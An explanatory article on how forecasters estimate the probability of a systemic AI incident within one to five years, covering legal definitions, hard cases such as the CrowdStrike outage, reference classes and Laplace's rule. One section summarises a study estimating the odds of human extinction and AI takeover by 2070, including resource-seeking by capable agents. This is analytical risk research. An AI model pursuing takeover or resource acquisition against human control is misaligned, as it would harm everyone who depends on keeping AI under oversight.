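# The probability of a systemic AI incident within one to five years: how estimates are made and why they differ

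## What counts as a systemic AI incident, and what a probability of one means

A systemic AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or behaviour causes harm that spreads across many organisations or sectors through things they share. An example would be a fault in one language model that thousands of firms use to approve payments. Published estimates of the probability of large harms from AI within a few years come from expert panels, forecasting websites and AI models, and range from well under 1% to above 20%. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they have answered different questions under similar names. Few of those questions use the word "systemic".

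### From an AI incident to a systemic one

The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich economies, has proposed a definition of "AI incident" that regulators in different countries could share. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legal rights, or property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for cases where harm was plausible but did not happen, including near misses.

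The term "AI incident" covers both a chatbot giving one patient dangerous advice and a model bringing down a national payment system. To distinguish them, lawyers and economists borrow the word "systemic" from finance, where it describes the breakdown of a whole system, often through losses that pass from one institution to the next. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) apply the idea to AI using four criteria: the scale of the damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual losses, possible irreversibility, and connections complex enough for failures to cascade.

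Harm can spread in several ways. If hundreds of applications rely on one model, a single error appears in hiring, lending and content moderation at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Separate models can also fail together if they were trained on similar data. A fault in shared infrastructure, such as a cloud provider or a channel for software updates, reaches customers who have nothing else in common. Tightly linked automated decisions leave no time for anyone to step in. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) relates this to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which minor failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. People may also react en masse to an AI system's output, as depositors might if a fabricated report of their bank's collapse reached all of them in one morning.

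None of these routes requires a malfunction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), systemic risks can arise when AI systems that work exactly as intended interact with one another and with markets or institutions. This is why the definition above uses the word "behaviour".

A large accident can remain local. If an AI pilot crashes an airliner and 200 people die, the direct harm is limited to the passengers, their families and one airline. The accident becomes systemic if the same software flies 3,000 other aircraft and they all have to be grounded.

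Small harms that add up are harder to separate out. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, used ten cases to test criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention. In one, users made non-consensual sexual images with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of some 6,700 an hour. Each image would score as a moderate harm and fall outside rules applied to one event at a time, but the millions together are severe. Gomez and colleagues call harms "standing conditions" if they continue at low severity across a large population, with no clear beginning or end. Hacker and colleagues, however, regard the Grok case as a nearly perfect example of systemic risk, because a social media platform amplified what the model produced. Both descriptions are defensible, but on the definition used here the case is cumulative harm, because the harm fell on individuals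 and did not pass from one organisation to another.

In the forecasting studies, a global catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within a five-year period, but Chin's threshold for "catastrophic" is several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Extinction means that nobody survives. These terms describe the size of the harm, and a systemic incident can be far smaller or kill nobody. An AI-related catastrophe also need not be systemic in the sense above. A pathogen that someone designed with a model's help could kill on that scale while spreading only through human contact, without any shared software or institution to carry it.

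### The definitions in EU law

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has two relevant terms, and neither amounts to "systemic incident". The official text is in the European Commission's *Article 3*. Under point 49, a "serious incident" is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
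- "a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure";
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Point 65 defines "systemic risk" as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning from a model into the products that others build on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged.

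The Act therefore has one term for an event, which need not spread and can involve a single death, and another for spread, which describes a risk rather than an event. The second term covers only risks from "high-impact" capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues call this a conceptual error, since an older or smaller model can do widespread damage if enough institutions depend on it. For forecasting, theirs is the stronger argument. An outage that began in a modest credit-scoring model at forty banks would be systemic by any ordinary standard, but a forecaster who followed point 65 to the letter would have to leave it out. The EU's code of practice for developers comes closer to the financial meaning. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes speed, chain reactions, difficulty of reversal, and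 damage out of proportion to the number of actors who set it off among the features that contribute to systemic risk.

The OECD's basic definition is wider than the EU's "serious incident" in three ways that affect counts. First, it covers any disruption of critical infrastructure, whereas the EU term covers only irreversible disruption. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), written for providers of high-risk systems, gives as examples the loss of records that nobody can reconstruct and damage to a power substation that would take years to replace. A week-long blackout would not qualify unless it also caused a death or another listed harm. Second, the OECD counts financial loss as harm to property, while the main test in the draft guidance is whether the property still serves its purpose. Third, the OECD includes all deliberate misuse, but the draft guidance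 includes only misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "systemic" in a third sense. Its "systemic risks" include effects on jobs and on human autonomy, which are slow changes rather than incidents.

### Four hard cases

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure was systemic because it spread through one shared piece of software, but its cause was an ordinary programming fault. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on Manifold, a website where users trade play money on future events, excludes traditional software bugs. A forecaster still has to decide whether a faulty update would count if an AI model wrote it and a human approved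 it. The draft EU guidance uses a but-for test, which is whether the harm, in its concrete form, would have occurred without the AI system's failure. An AI-written bug could meet that test, though a stricter judge might blame the approval. The forecaster must also choose whether to measure scale by the number of machines, the direct losses or the knock-on costs of cancelled flights and operations. Most of the computers worked again within about ten days, so even an AI-caused repeat might be too easy to reverse to count under the EU wording.

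The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was over much faster. US share prices plunged within minutes and regained most of the loss in about half an hour. US regulators traced the start to one fund's program, which sold about $4 billion of index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs then traded the contracts rapidly among themselves. The forecaster has to decide whether fixed trading rules are AI at all, and whether the interaction of many programs can count as a cause when none of them failed individually. The forecaster also has to decide when to measure the loss, which was enormous on paper at the lowest point but had mostly been recovered by the close. Manifold's rules exclude this crash by name, as a temporary and zero-sum event. The mechanism was systemic, though, so the crash is better described as a near miss. It is evidence about how a systemic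 incident could start, even though it doesn't add to the count of serious ones.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and on 27 January the chip maker Nvidia lost close to $600 billion in market value. Hardly anyone would call this an AI incident, because the model did nothing harmful and investors were revising their view of what chips would be worth. Yet a literal reader of the formal definitions could record it as the largest AI incident in history, because the fall would not have happened without the model, which meets the but-for test, and the OECD accepts indirect causes and financial harm. Classifying the case requires a decision about cause, namely whether a reaction to news about AI counts, or only a reaction to something false or harmful that an AI system produced, like the invented bank collapse. It also requires a decision about scale,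 namely whether a change in share prices is a loss or only a transfer between investors. Nvidia's value recovered within months, so the answer could again depend on when the loss is measured.

AI-assisted fraud, by contrast, has millions of victims, modest individual losses and no single date. Bengio and colleagues report ample evidence that criminals use AI for scams, but little systematic data on how common or how severe the harm is. Fraud existed before AI, so the forecaster must decide how much of it to attribute to AI, and whether AI counts as a cause when a criminal uses it as a tool. Manifold's rules exclude AI that people use merely as a tool, include campaigns that an AI system largely runs itself, and leave cases in between without a result. They also exclude cumulative damage, whereas Perset and Aranda allow that small incidents may accumulate into a serious one. If cumulative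 damage does count, the forecaster must measure it over a set period, such as a calendar year, and against a baseline. Gomez and colleagues suggest a practice from financial services, where firms monitor fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed a set tolerance. Ordinary AI-assisted fraud is cumulative, but it would become systemic if, for example, one voice-cloning tool defeated the telephone checks that most banks rely on and those banks all had to suspend payments.

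### Size in place of spread

Most published questions use deaths or financial losses as the measure, which avoids these decisions about spread. As a result, local accidents can qualify while more widespread failures do not. Manifold's question counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths meet its $1 billion threshold, and its qualifying examples include the crash of an AI-piloted aircraft and the collapse of an AI-designed building. An AI failure that stopped work at 5,000 companies and cost $900 million would not qualify. California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, similarly uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

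There are good practical reasons for this. Deaths are easier to count than links between organisations, and people disagree less about how to judge a question that includes a number. But the resulting probability is at best a stand-in for the probability of a systemic incident, and it can be too high or too low.

### What the probability of a single event means

When a forecaster gives such an event a 5% chance by the end of 2030, the figure is a subjective probability, meaning a degree of belief given what the forecaster knows. It isn't a frequency counted from past cases, because this period happens only once. For example, suppose a ticket pays $100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 5% would consider $5 a fair price, and would buy the ticket for less or sell it for more.

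Beliefs about events that happen only once, such as the next five years, can obey the laws of probability, although a stricter view applies probability only to things that repeat, such as coin tosses. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed this separately in the 1920s and 1930s. They also showed that a person whose beliefs break those laws will accept bets that lose whatever happens. For example, suppose someone gives 6% to an AI accident with at least 1,000 deaths but only 4% to one with at least 100. That person will pay $6 for a ticket that pays $100 if the larger accident happens, and will sell a $100 ticket on the smaller one for $4. They lose $2 if neither accident happens. They also lose $2 if 1,000 people die, because the two payouts cancel. If 300 die, they lose $102, because they must pay out on the ticket they sold and collect nothing on the one they bought.

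Consistency of this sort rules out very little. One person can believe 0.1% and another 30%, each without contradiction, because they have different evidence or weigh it differently. A forecaster's probabilities can be checked against outcomes over many unrelated questions. About one in ten of the events given a 10% chance should happen. This match between stated probabilities and how often events happen is called calibration.

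A percentage also needs a time window. A constant risk of 1% a year comes to about 4.9% over five years, so two forecasters who agree can quote figures that differ almost fivefold. Strictly, forecasters estimate the chance that a judge will rule that the event occurred. On Manifold, the judge is the user who wrote the question, and in this case that user has promised not to bet on it.

### Who the forecasters are

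The published figures come from four kinds of source, including domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts work on the subject itself, for example as machine-learning researchers, security engineers or biologists. They understand the mechanisms, but few of them have ever had their predictions scored. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers select for high measured accuracy on earlier short-range questions, many of them about politics and economics. Those questions mostly concerned events that were more frequent and closer in time than an AI disaster.

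Forecasting platform users choose to take part. Manifold users trade, and the market price serves as the probability. Users of Metaculus, another large site, enter probabilities directly, and the site combines them. A popular question may draw hundreds of people and an obscure one fewer than a dozen, but the headline percentage doesn't show how many took part. AI models are the newest group of forecasters. A language model receives the question, often with recent news articles, and returns a probability within minutes at little cost. It has usually read a lot of what human forecasters wrote on the same subject, so its agreement with them is weaker confirmation than it seems.

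## Reference classes: which past events are similar enough to learn from

No one has a long enough record of systemic AI incidents to calculate how often they happen. Forecasters who want a numerical estimate therefore have to start from similar events, and two careful forecasters can choose different ones.

### The outside view and the inside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across the distinction forecasters use here while helping to write a school textbook in the 1970s. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls that after a year's work each team member wrote down how long a finished draft would take. Their answers centred on two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished, and could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated this team slightly below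 average. The book took another eight years. Fox had known about the other teams but had not thought of them when making his own optimistic estimate.

The team had taken the inside view, which means reasoning from details of the case such as the outline, the chapters already written and the pace so far. The outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Those cases form a reference class, and the frequency of an outcome within the class is its base rate. Kahneman recommends using the base rate as a first estimate, then adjusting it for what is known about the particular case. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman in New York should start with the average for women in the city and raise the estimate on learning that her son plays centre for his school basketball team.

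Suppose many banks use the same AI model to approve payments. On the inside view, a forecaster would look at how the banks test updates to the model and whether their staff could approve payments by hand. On the outside view, the forecaster would ask how often faults in shared banking software have stopped payments before.

Kahneman regards the accuracy of Fox's figures as a fluke and defends the outside view on general grounds. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past. In the last of the forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015, trained forecasters were more accurate when they reported using comparison classes. This is some evidence for the outside view, but it is only a correlation, and the questions were about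 politics and economics over months, where earlier cases are easier to find than they are for AI.

### The reference class problem

Kahneman adds that the outside view works if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Suppose a bank plans to let a language model decide on business loans. Two of the bank's last 40 software projects failed badly, which suggests a 5% risk. Of 12 other banks that automated their loan decisions, three had to reverse the change, which suggests 25%. Both counts are correct, and the new project belongs to both classes. The bank could look for a narrower class with cases more like the new project, such as its own earlier uses of language models for loans, but narrower classes contain fewer cases, and this one has none.

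Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. A forecaster who reports a personal 5% still needs a reason for starting from one set of cases and not another. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that if the choice of outside view is subjective, the outside view itself begins to look like another inside view. That overstates the difficulty, because a forecaster who names a reference class lets other people see that judgement and object to it.

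### Six candidate classes

Recorded AI incidents seem a natural first reference class because they all involve AI. The best-known list, the AI Incident Database, is public and relies heavily on press reports. Globaia, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, gives fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. According to TechRound (2026), the news site Cybernews counted 346 for 2025, including 179 deepfakes. A deepfake scam can ruin its victim, but it is poor evidence about failures that spread from one organisation to another. Incidents with AI agents, which are systems that take actions themselves, are more relevant. The AI Incident Database (2026) notes a "pronounced cluster" of these in its roundup for February to April. Its roundup for May to July (AI Incident Database, 2026) groups together cases in which agents acted on accounts, infrastructure or money.

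The size of this class depends heavily on who is counting. The database's entry numbers had reached 1618 by July 2026, while an automated OECD monitor of news reports listed about 14,652 incidents and hazards. The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the same data to track how coverage shifts between themes, and TIME reports that growth has been uneven across types of harm. A steep rise in the total may reflect more use of AI or more journalists writing about it, so extrapolating the count would probably exaggerate the growth of serious harm. Judging by the severity of past incidents could instead underestimate future harm, because most of them happened before organisations gave AI systems much control over anything critical.

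Large cyber incidents and software outages are a closer match for how harm spreads. In June 2017 attackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to Ukrainian tax software. It disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many other firms, and the US government put the damage at more than $10 billion. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 also reached its victims through a routine update channel. An AI model that thousands of firms rent from one supplier creates the same kind of dependence. But a crashed computer is obvious and engineers can usually restore it, while a model that wrongly rejects one claim in fifty may go on doing so for months. A forecaster who relies on past outages may therefore underestimate the damage from a fault that nobody detects. AI also had no causal role in most of these outages, so using their full frequency will overestimate the chance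 of an AI-caused incident today.

Automated trading has the longest record of software making consequential decisions faster than people can stop it. On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital installed new trading software incorrectly, and old code sent out millions of unintended orders. Knight lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. In the flash crash of 2010, many firms' programs made matters worse by reacting to one another, as AI agents from different companies might. But stock markets have unusually good means of recovery. Exchanges can halt trading, every order leaves a record, and after the flash crash exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Trading failures therefore make the harm from AI incidents look too easy to reverse, since a hospital, for example, cannot undo a week of wrong doses. They may also make failure look too frequent, because few other industries connect competing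 programs so tightly.

Accidents in new hazardous technologies show what can happen when an industry is still learning how its systems fail. Examples include the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people. AI systems are also complex, and their operators also face commercial or political pressure to keep them running. But a reactor stays in one place, its operator needs a licence, and engineers can measure exposure in years of operation. A developer can put a new AI model into a million workplaces in a day, and there is no agreed AI equivalent of a reactor-year. This reference class is likely to overstate deaths, because most AI systems control nothing as dangerous as a reactor core. It may understate frequency if the forecaster averages over the industry's whole life, which includes the safer decades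 after early accidents forced changes in design and training.

Data on product recalls are plentiful. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), a study of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, collected several US figures. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within 50 years of production, and 8.2% for a defect that could kill. Of the new drugs that regulators approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% had a safety problem after reaching the market, but companies withdrew only 1.35% over safety. Recalls resemble AI failures in that one design fault affects every buyer at once. However, a recall often comes before anyone is hurt, and recall rates depend more on how strict regulators are. Car recalls became more common over the decades, apparently because safety standards rose. Counting a recall as equivalent to a systemic incident therefore gives a probability that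 is far too high.

Sceptics of AI risk tend to first mention the class of inventions that people feared at the time, arguing that the predicted disasters did not happen. AI resembles those inventions in that people began to worry before there was much evidence either way. However, somebody has to decide afterwards which inventions had seemed threatening, and fear may have prevented harm by leading to precautions. The absence of a world-ending disaster is also the wrong measure for systemic incidents. No invention has killed everyone, but several have caused disasters far above the severity thresholds in current forecasting questions. Someone who concludes from humanity's survival that nothing serious will happen will therefore set the probability too low.

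Of the six reference classes, outages and cyber incidents are the best starting point for estimating the probability of an incident within five years, because they involve the same dependence on shared suppliers. Records of AI incidents are more useful for adjusting that estimate, since they show which mistakes AI systems make and what people allow them to do.

### A worked case: extinction and takeover by 2070

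In one study, Freitas-Groff worked through many reference classes and wrote down every step. The subject is much more extreme than a systemic incident. The study covers the period to 2070 and concerns human extinction from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people across the board, and the share of humanity's resources that such an AI might take over. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic.

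The probability of extinction ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The table gives the 50-year figures for the five classes relevant to extinction.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out when a more capable species arrived | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
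| Products with a serious defect | almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems to date, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
| Other suspected extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0 | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The product figures are for defects, not extinction, so they apply only if any serious defect in a superhuman AI would kill everyone. Freitas-Groff gives them little weight. The figures for past inventions come from a formula that gives a probability above zero even for an event that has never happened. They also depend on what counts as one case. Counting each category of threatening invention as one case gives 5%, while one way of counting the inventions individually gives 0.6%.

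The analogy behind the high end is the arrival of human beings. About half of the species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out shortly after people reached their territory, and so did 67% of the genera, the broader groups to which species belong. Freitas-Groff notes that no other single class gives a probability of extinction in the middle or upper double digits. (Car recalls reach 58.5%, but a recall isn't an extinction.)

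This figure depends on which reference class humans are placed in, even when the fossil evidence is the same. If the class is humans, the frequency is 67%. Great apes have four living genera, and only ours is known to have driven others to extinction, so the average for that class is about 17%. For primates, with 72 genera, it is 0.9%. The frequency also depends on location. Where humans arrived suddenly, as in Australia and the Americas, they apparently drove 62–80% of the megafauna to extinction, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. A forecaster who expects AI to become superhuman abruptly would have some reason to prefer the 62–80% range.

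The estimate also depends on the pace assumed. The megafauna died out over thousands of years, and a species that worked at the human pace would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. Freitas-Groff gave half the weight to that pace and half to the assumption that a superhuman AI would do as much computation within 50 years as all human brains had done up to the time of the extinctions.

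The method of averaging makes an even larger difference. Across all the classes, the ordinary weighted mean is about 4%, while the geometric mean, which is much more sensitive to small values, is about 0.03%.

The estimates for takeover are higher, from 5% to 60%, with averages of 16% to 26%. They are based largely on shares of resources, such as the share of the world's land that humans use (about half) and government spending as a share of US GDP (about 44%). Freitas-Groff uses such shares to estimate how much a superhuman AI would control. Because these shares don't measure how often an event happens, the takeover and extinction figures aren't directly comparable, and the higher figures for takeover don't simply mean that it is the likelier outcome.

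None of this can be scaled down to the next five years. The study's ten-year extinction estimates, with a weighted mean of about 1% and a geometric mean of 0.007%, start from the arrival of superhuman AI. A forecaster would first need the probability that it arrives within those five years, which can't be estimated from animal extinctions.

### Whether AI catastrophe has a reference class at all

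The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that exercises of this kind cannot produce meaningful odds. Their essay, Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is mainly about what governments should do with such numbers, but one part of it is an argument about reference classes. It has four premises:

1. Most estimates of risk are inductive, meaning that they rest on past observations. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accident records of similar drivers.
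2. The accuracy of such an estimate depends on how similar the process behind the past events is to the process that would produce the new one.
3. Similarity is a matter of degree. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. With car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%. With political events the choice is much looser: in 2015 a Greek exit from the euro could have counted as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.
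4. Human extinction from AI is far less similar to its proposed classes than even these political events are to theirs. Animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths tell us nothing about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and those are the main uncertainties.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that past events can offer qualitative lessons about human extinction from AI but can't be used to estimate its probability. They accept that no event has one clearly correct reference class, so they object to how much past events differ from this one, not to reference classes in general.

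The disagreement is therefore about the fourth premise, which is hard to dispute as a statement about whether superintelligence will arrive but weaker as a statement about what would happen afterwards. Many arguments for AI risk rest on claims about intelligence in general, such as that capable agents will seek resources whatever their goals. Freitas-Groff points out that such claims should also apply to intelligent animals, where they can be checked. Animals provide some evidence, but it is limited and mixed, since humans displaced many species and the other great apes are not known to have wiped out any.

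On another point, Freitas-Groff's results support the sceptics. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that scientists can estimate the risk of a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has observed one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and physics connects an asteroid's size to its frequency. AI has no comparable law. Freitas-Groff tried to extrapolate from the deaths in recorded AI incidents to 8 billion deaths, using several standard statistical curves. From the same data, two of the curves gave a yearly probability of zero and a third gave about 1 in 43,000. None of them passed a test of how well it fitted the data.

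Another complaint is that the outside view turns into "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to earlier inventions that people feared for no good reason, the other compares it to the arrival of humans among the mammoths, and neither can settle the argument. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has also objected that people use the phrase "outside view" to end a discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that a reference class should open the discussion, but gives three reasons why this problem is less damaging than it looks: some classes are plainly more plausible than others, the spread across them still indicates a reasonable range, and comparing them shows which analogy a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate.

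The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of nearly 1,700, which is too wide to help anyone choose between 1% and 5%. The range does give someone who is 90% sure of extinction, or who puts it at one in a billion, some reason to explain why AI is so unlike everything on the list. But it limits the answer only if at least some of the classes are informative. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that, and more analogies of the same quality would not change their minds.

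A better way to settle which cases belong in a reference class is to find out why they behave alike. *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017) uses the example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for test scores, the schools have a motive and the means to raise scores without teaching better. Anyone who understands this can also see where the law will not apply. A shoe factory has no reason to falsify its sales to influence a central bank's view of the economy, because its sales are too small a part of the total.

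Ordinary systemic incidents come much closer to having such an explanation. A fault spreads when many organisations depend on one component, when it takes effect before anyone can intervene, and when they have no other way of doing the work. By that standard, the CrowdStrike outage is a relevant precedent even though AI did not cause it, while the recall of a single car model mostly isn't. The fourth premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also much weaker here. A bad model update that freezes payments at forty banks requires neither superintelligence nor a loss of control over it, and each step has happened before with conventional software. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think that forecasts of AI's economic effects are more achievable than forecasts of extinction. There are fewer precedents for AI agents at several companies triggering one another, and the trading failures are about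 the closest. In either case, past outages give some idea of how often shared systems fail, but not of what share of those failures AI will cause by 2031.

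## Base rates: from recorded events to a probability over one to five years

A forecaster has to turn the count of past events in a reference class into a probability for a stated period. Suppose the class is large outages and cyber incidents, and the forecaster decides that two of them, NotPetya and the faulty CrowdStrike update, spread far enough to count in the ten years from 2017 to 2026. That is a rate of 0.2 a year. If the forecaster also guesses that AI will cause one in ten such failures in the next few years, the rate for AI-caused failures is 0.02, or 2% a year.

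Both inputs are weak. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and two events in ten years give a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.7 events a year for the true rate. Converting the yearly rate to a five-year probability also requires an assumption about growth, which can change the answer severalfold.

### From a yearly rate to a longer period

The 2% is a hazard rate, meaning the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Multiplying it by five gives 10%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts the futures in which the event happens more than once. To correct for this, divide the five years into many short intervals and multiply together the chances of getting through each one safely. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e^(−rT), where r is the yearly rate, T is the number of years and e is about 2.718. The probability of at least one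 event is therefore

1 − e^(−rT).

With r = 0.02 and T = 5, this is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%.

If the rate changes from year to year, the forecaster adds up the yearly rates and uses the total in place of rT. A rate that starts at 2% and doubles every year adds up to 62% over five years (2% + 4% + 8% + 16% + 32%), which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.62), or about 46%. More than half of the 62% comes from the fifth year.

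| How the rate changes each year | Next year | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2% | 4% |
| Stays the same | 2% | 9.5% |
| Rises by half | 2% | 23% |
| Doubles | 2% | 46% |

Forecasters in the top and bottom rows agree about the coming year, but their five-year estimates differ by a factor of about twelve. That difference could come entirely from disagreement about how fast organisations will hand critical work to AI and whether safeguards will keep up, even if the forecasters agree about every past event. Two events in a decade are too few to show whether the rate is already growing.

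### When nothing has happened yet

A forecaster who counts only systemic incidents caused by AI may find none above the severity threshold. Dividing zero by the number of years gives a yearly probability of zero, which is too low. Forecasters often use Laplace's rule instead. If there were S events in n years, the rule estimates the chance of an event next year as (S + 1)/(n + 2). This formula follows from assuming that every yearly probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any evidence came in.

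With no events in n years, the chance for next year is 1/(n + 2), so the chance of another quiet year is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If that year is quiet too, the chance for the one after it is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, nearly everything cancels. The chance of T more quiet years is (n + 1)/(n + T + 1), and the chance of at least one event is

T/(n + T + 1).

At the end of 2026, n depends on when the count starts. It could start in 2022, when ChatGPT brought language models into mass use; in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the deep-learning boom; or in 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop founded AI as a research field.

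| Count starts in | Quiet years | Next year | Next five years | Next five years, with 2% as the starting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 17% | 50% | 9% |
| 2012 | 14 | 6% | 25% | 7% |
| 1956 | 70 | 1% | 7% | 4% |

Every row is based on the same evidence, that no qualifying incident has happened. But a count from 1956 includes decades in which AI systems controlled almost nothing and could hardly have caused a systemic incident, so those years are poor evidence about today's systems. A count from 2022 leaves them out, but four years of data are too few to outweigh the initial assumption in Laplace's rule. The resulting 50% has little to do with AI, because the rule uses only the number of years without an incident. It would give the same figure for a $1 billion outage and for human extinction.

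*Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces the problem to the rule's starting assumption that, before any evidence, the event has a 50% chance of happening in the first year. This is why the rule usually overstates the chance of unprecedented events. The remedy is to choose a lower starting chance based on reference classes or common sense. The last column of the table uses the 2% from the outage example, which replaces the 1 in the formula's denominator with 49. The start date then matters much less, but the answer depends heavily on the 2%, and therefore on the guess that AI will cause one failure in ten.

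The unit of time can also change the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets 33%. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's replacement assumes that events arrive at a constant but unknown rate. After S events in T years, it puts the chance of no event in the next t years at

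(1 + t/T)^−(S+1).

This gives five-year probabilities of 56%, 26% and 7% for the three start dates above, so the unit matters far less than the start date. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their version still overestimates the probability when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

The estimate from their formula depends heavily on whether the count is really zero. If the forecaster accepts one qualifying event since 2012, the five-year probability rises from 26% to 46%. The count can depend on how the question is worded. For example, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books as an AI incident with economic harm. The settlement is not systemic in the sense used here, but it might count if the question asked only for an AI incident costing $1 billion.

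Calendar years may be the wrong measure of exposure. Suppose the use of AI in critical work doubles every year and each unit of use is equally risky. All use to date then adds up to twice last year's amount, while the next five years will bring 62 times last year's amount. With use in place of time, the formula gives 62/(2 + 62), or 97%. This isn't a credible forecast, but it shows that if use is growing this fast, a record without incidents covers little exposure compared with what is to come, and nearly all of the answer comes from the starting assumption.

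Different methods give more similar answers when there are more past events to count. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the probability of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile by 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, their formula gave 62%, and Laplace's rule with a monthly count gave 76%. Using 14 earthquakes since 1906, their formula gave 56%, and Laplace's rule with a yearly count gave about 60%.

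### One history of solar storms, several answers

Solar storms have a longer record than AI incidents, and their frequency does not depend on investment or regulation. The forecasting group Samotsvety used several methods to estimate the chance per decade of a storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859.

| Method | Chance per decade |
|---|---|
| Fit a curve to recent storms and extend it to the extremes | 0.7% |
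| Treat the next 165 years as equally likely to bring such a storm or not, since the last 165 brought none | 4.1% |
| Use a longer reconstructed record, with one such storm about every 151 years | 6.4% |
| Apply Laplace's rule from 1859 | 11.3% |
| Apply Laplace's rule and also count the storm of May 1921 | 17.2% |

The last row uses a different set of events. Without it, the estimates still range from 0.7% to 11.3%, a factor of 16. The lowest comes from the researcher David Roodman, who assumes that ordinary storms are informative about extreme ones. His method implies that there was only about an 11% chance of at least one Carrington-sized storm in the past 165 years.

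The estimates in the table disagree less than they appear to. Roodman's 95% range reaches 11.9%, so it includes every figure except the one that counts the 1921 storm. The 11.3% figure counts the 1859 storm as an event in a record that starts with that storm. Sevilla and Erdil advise against this, because a record that someone chose to start at an event will always contain at least one event. Their correction lowers the figure to 5.7%, close to the middle of the table.

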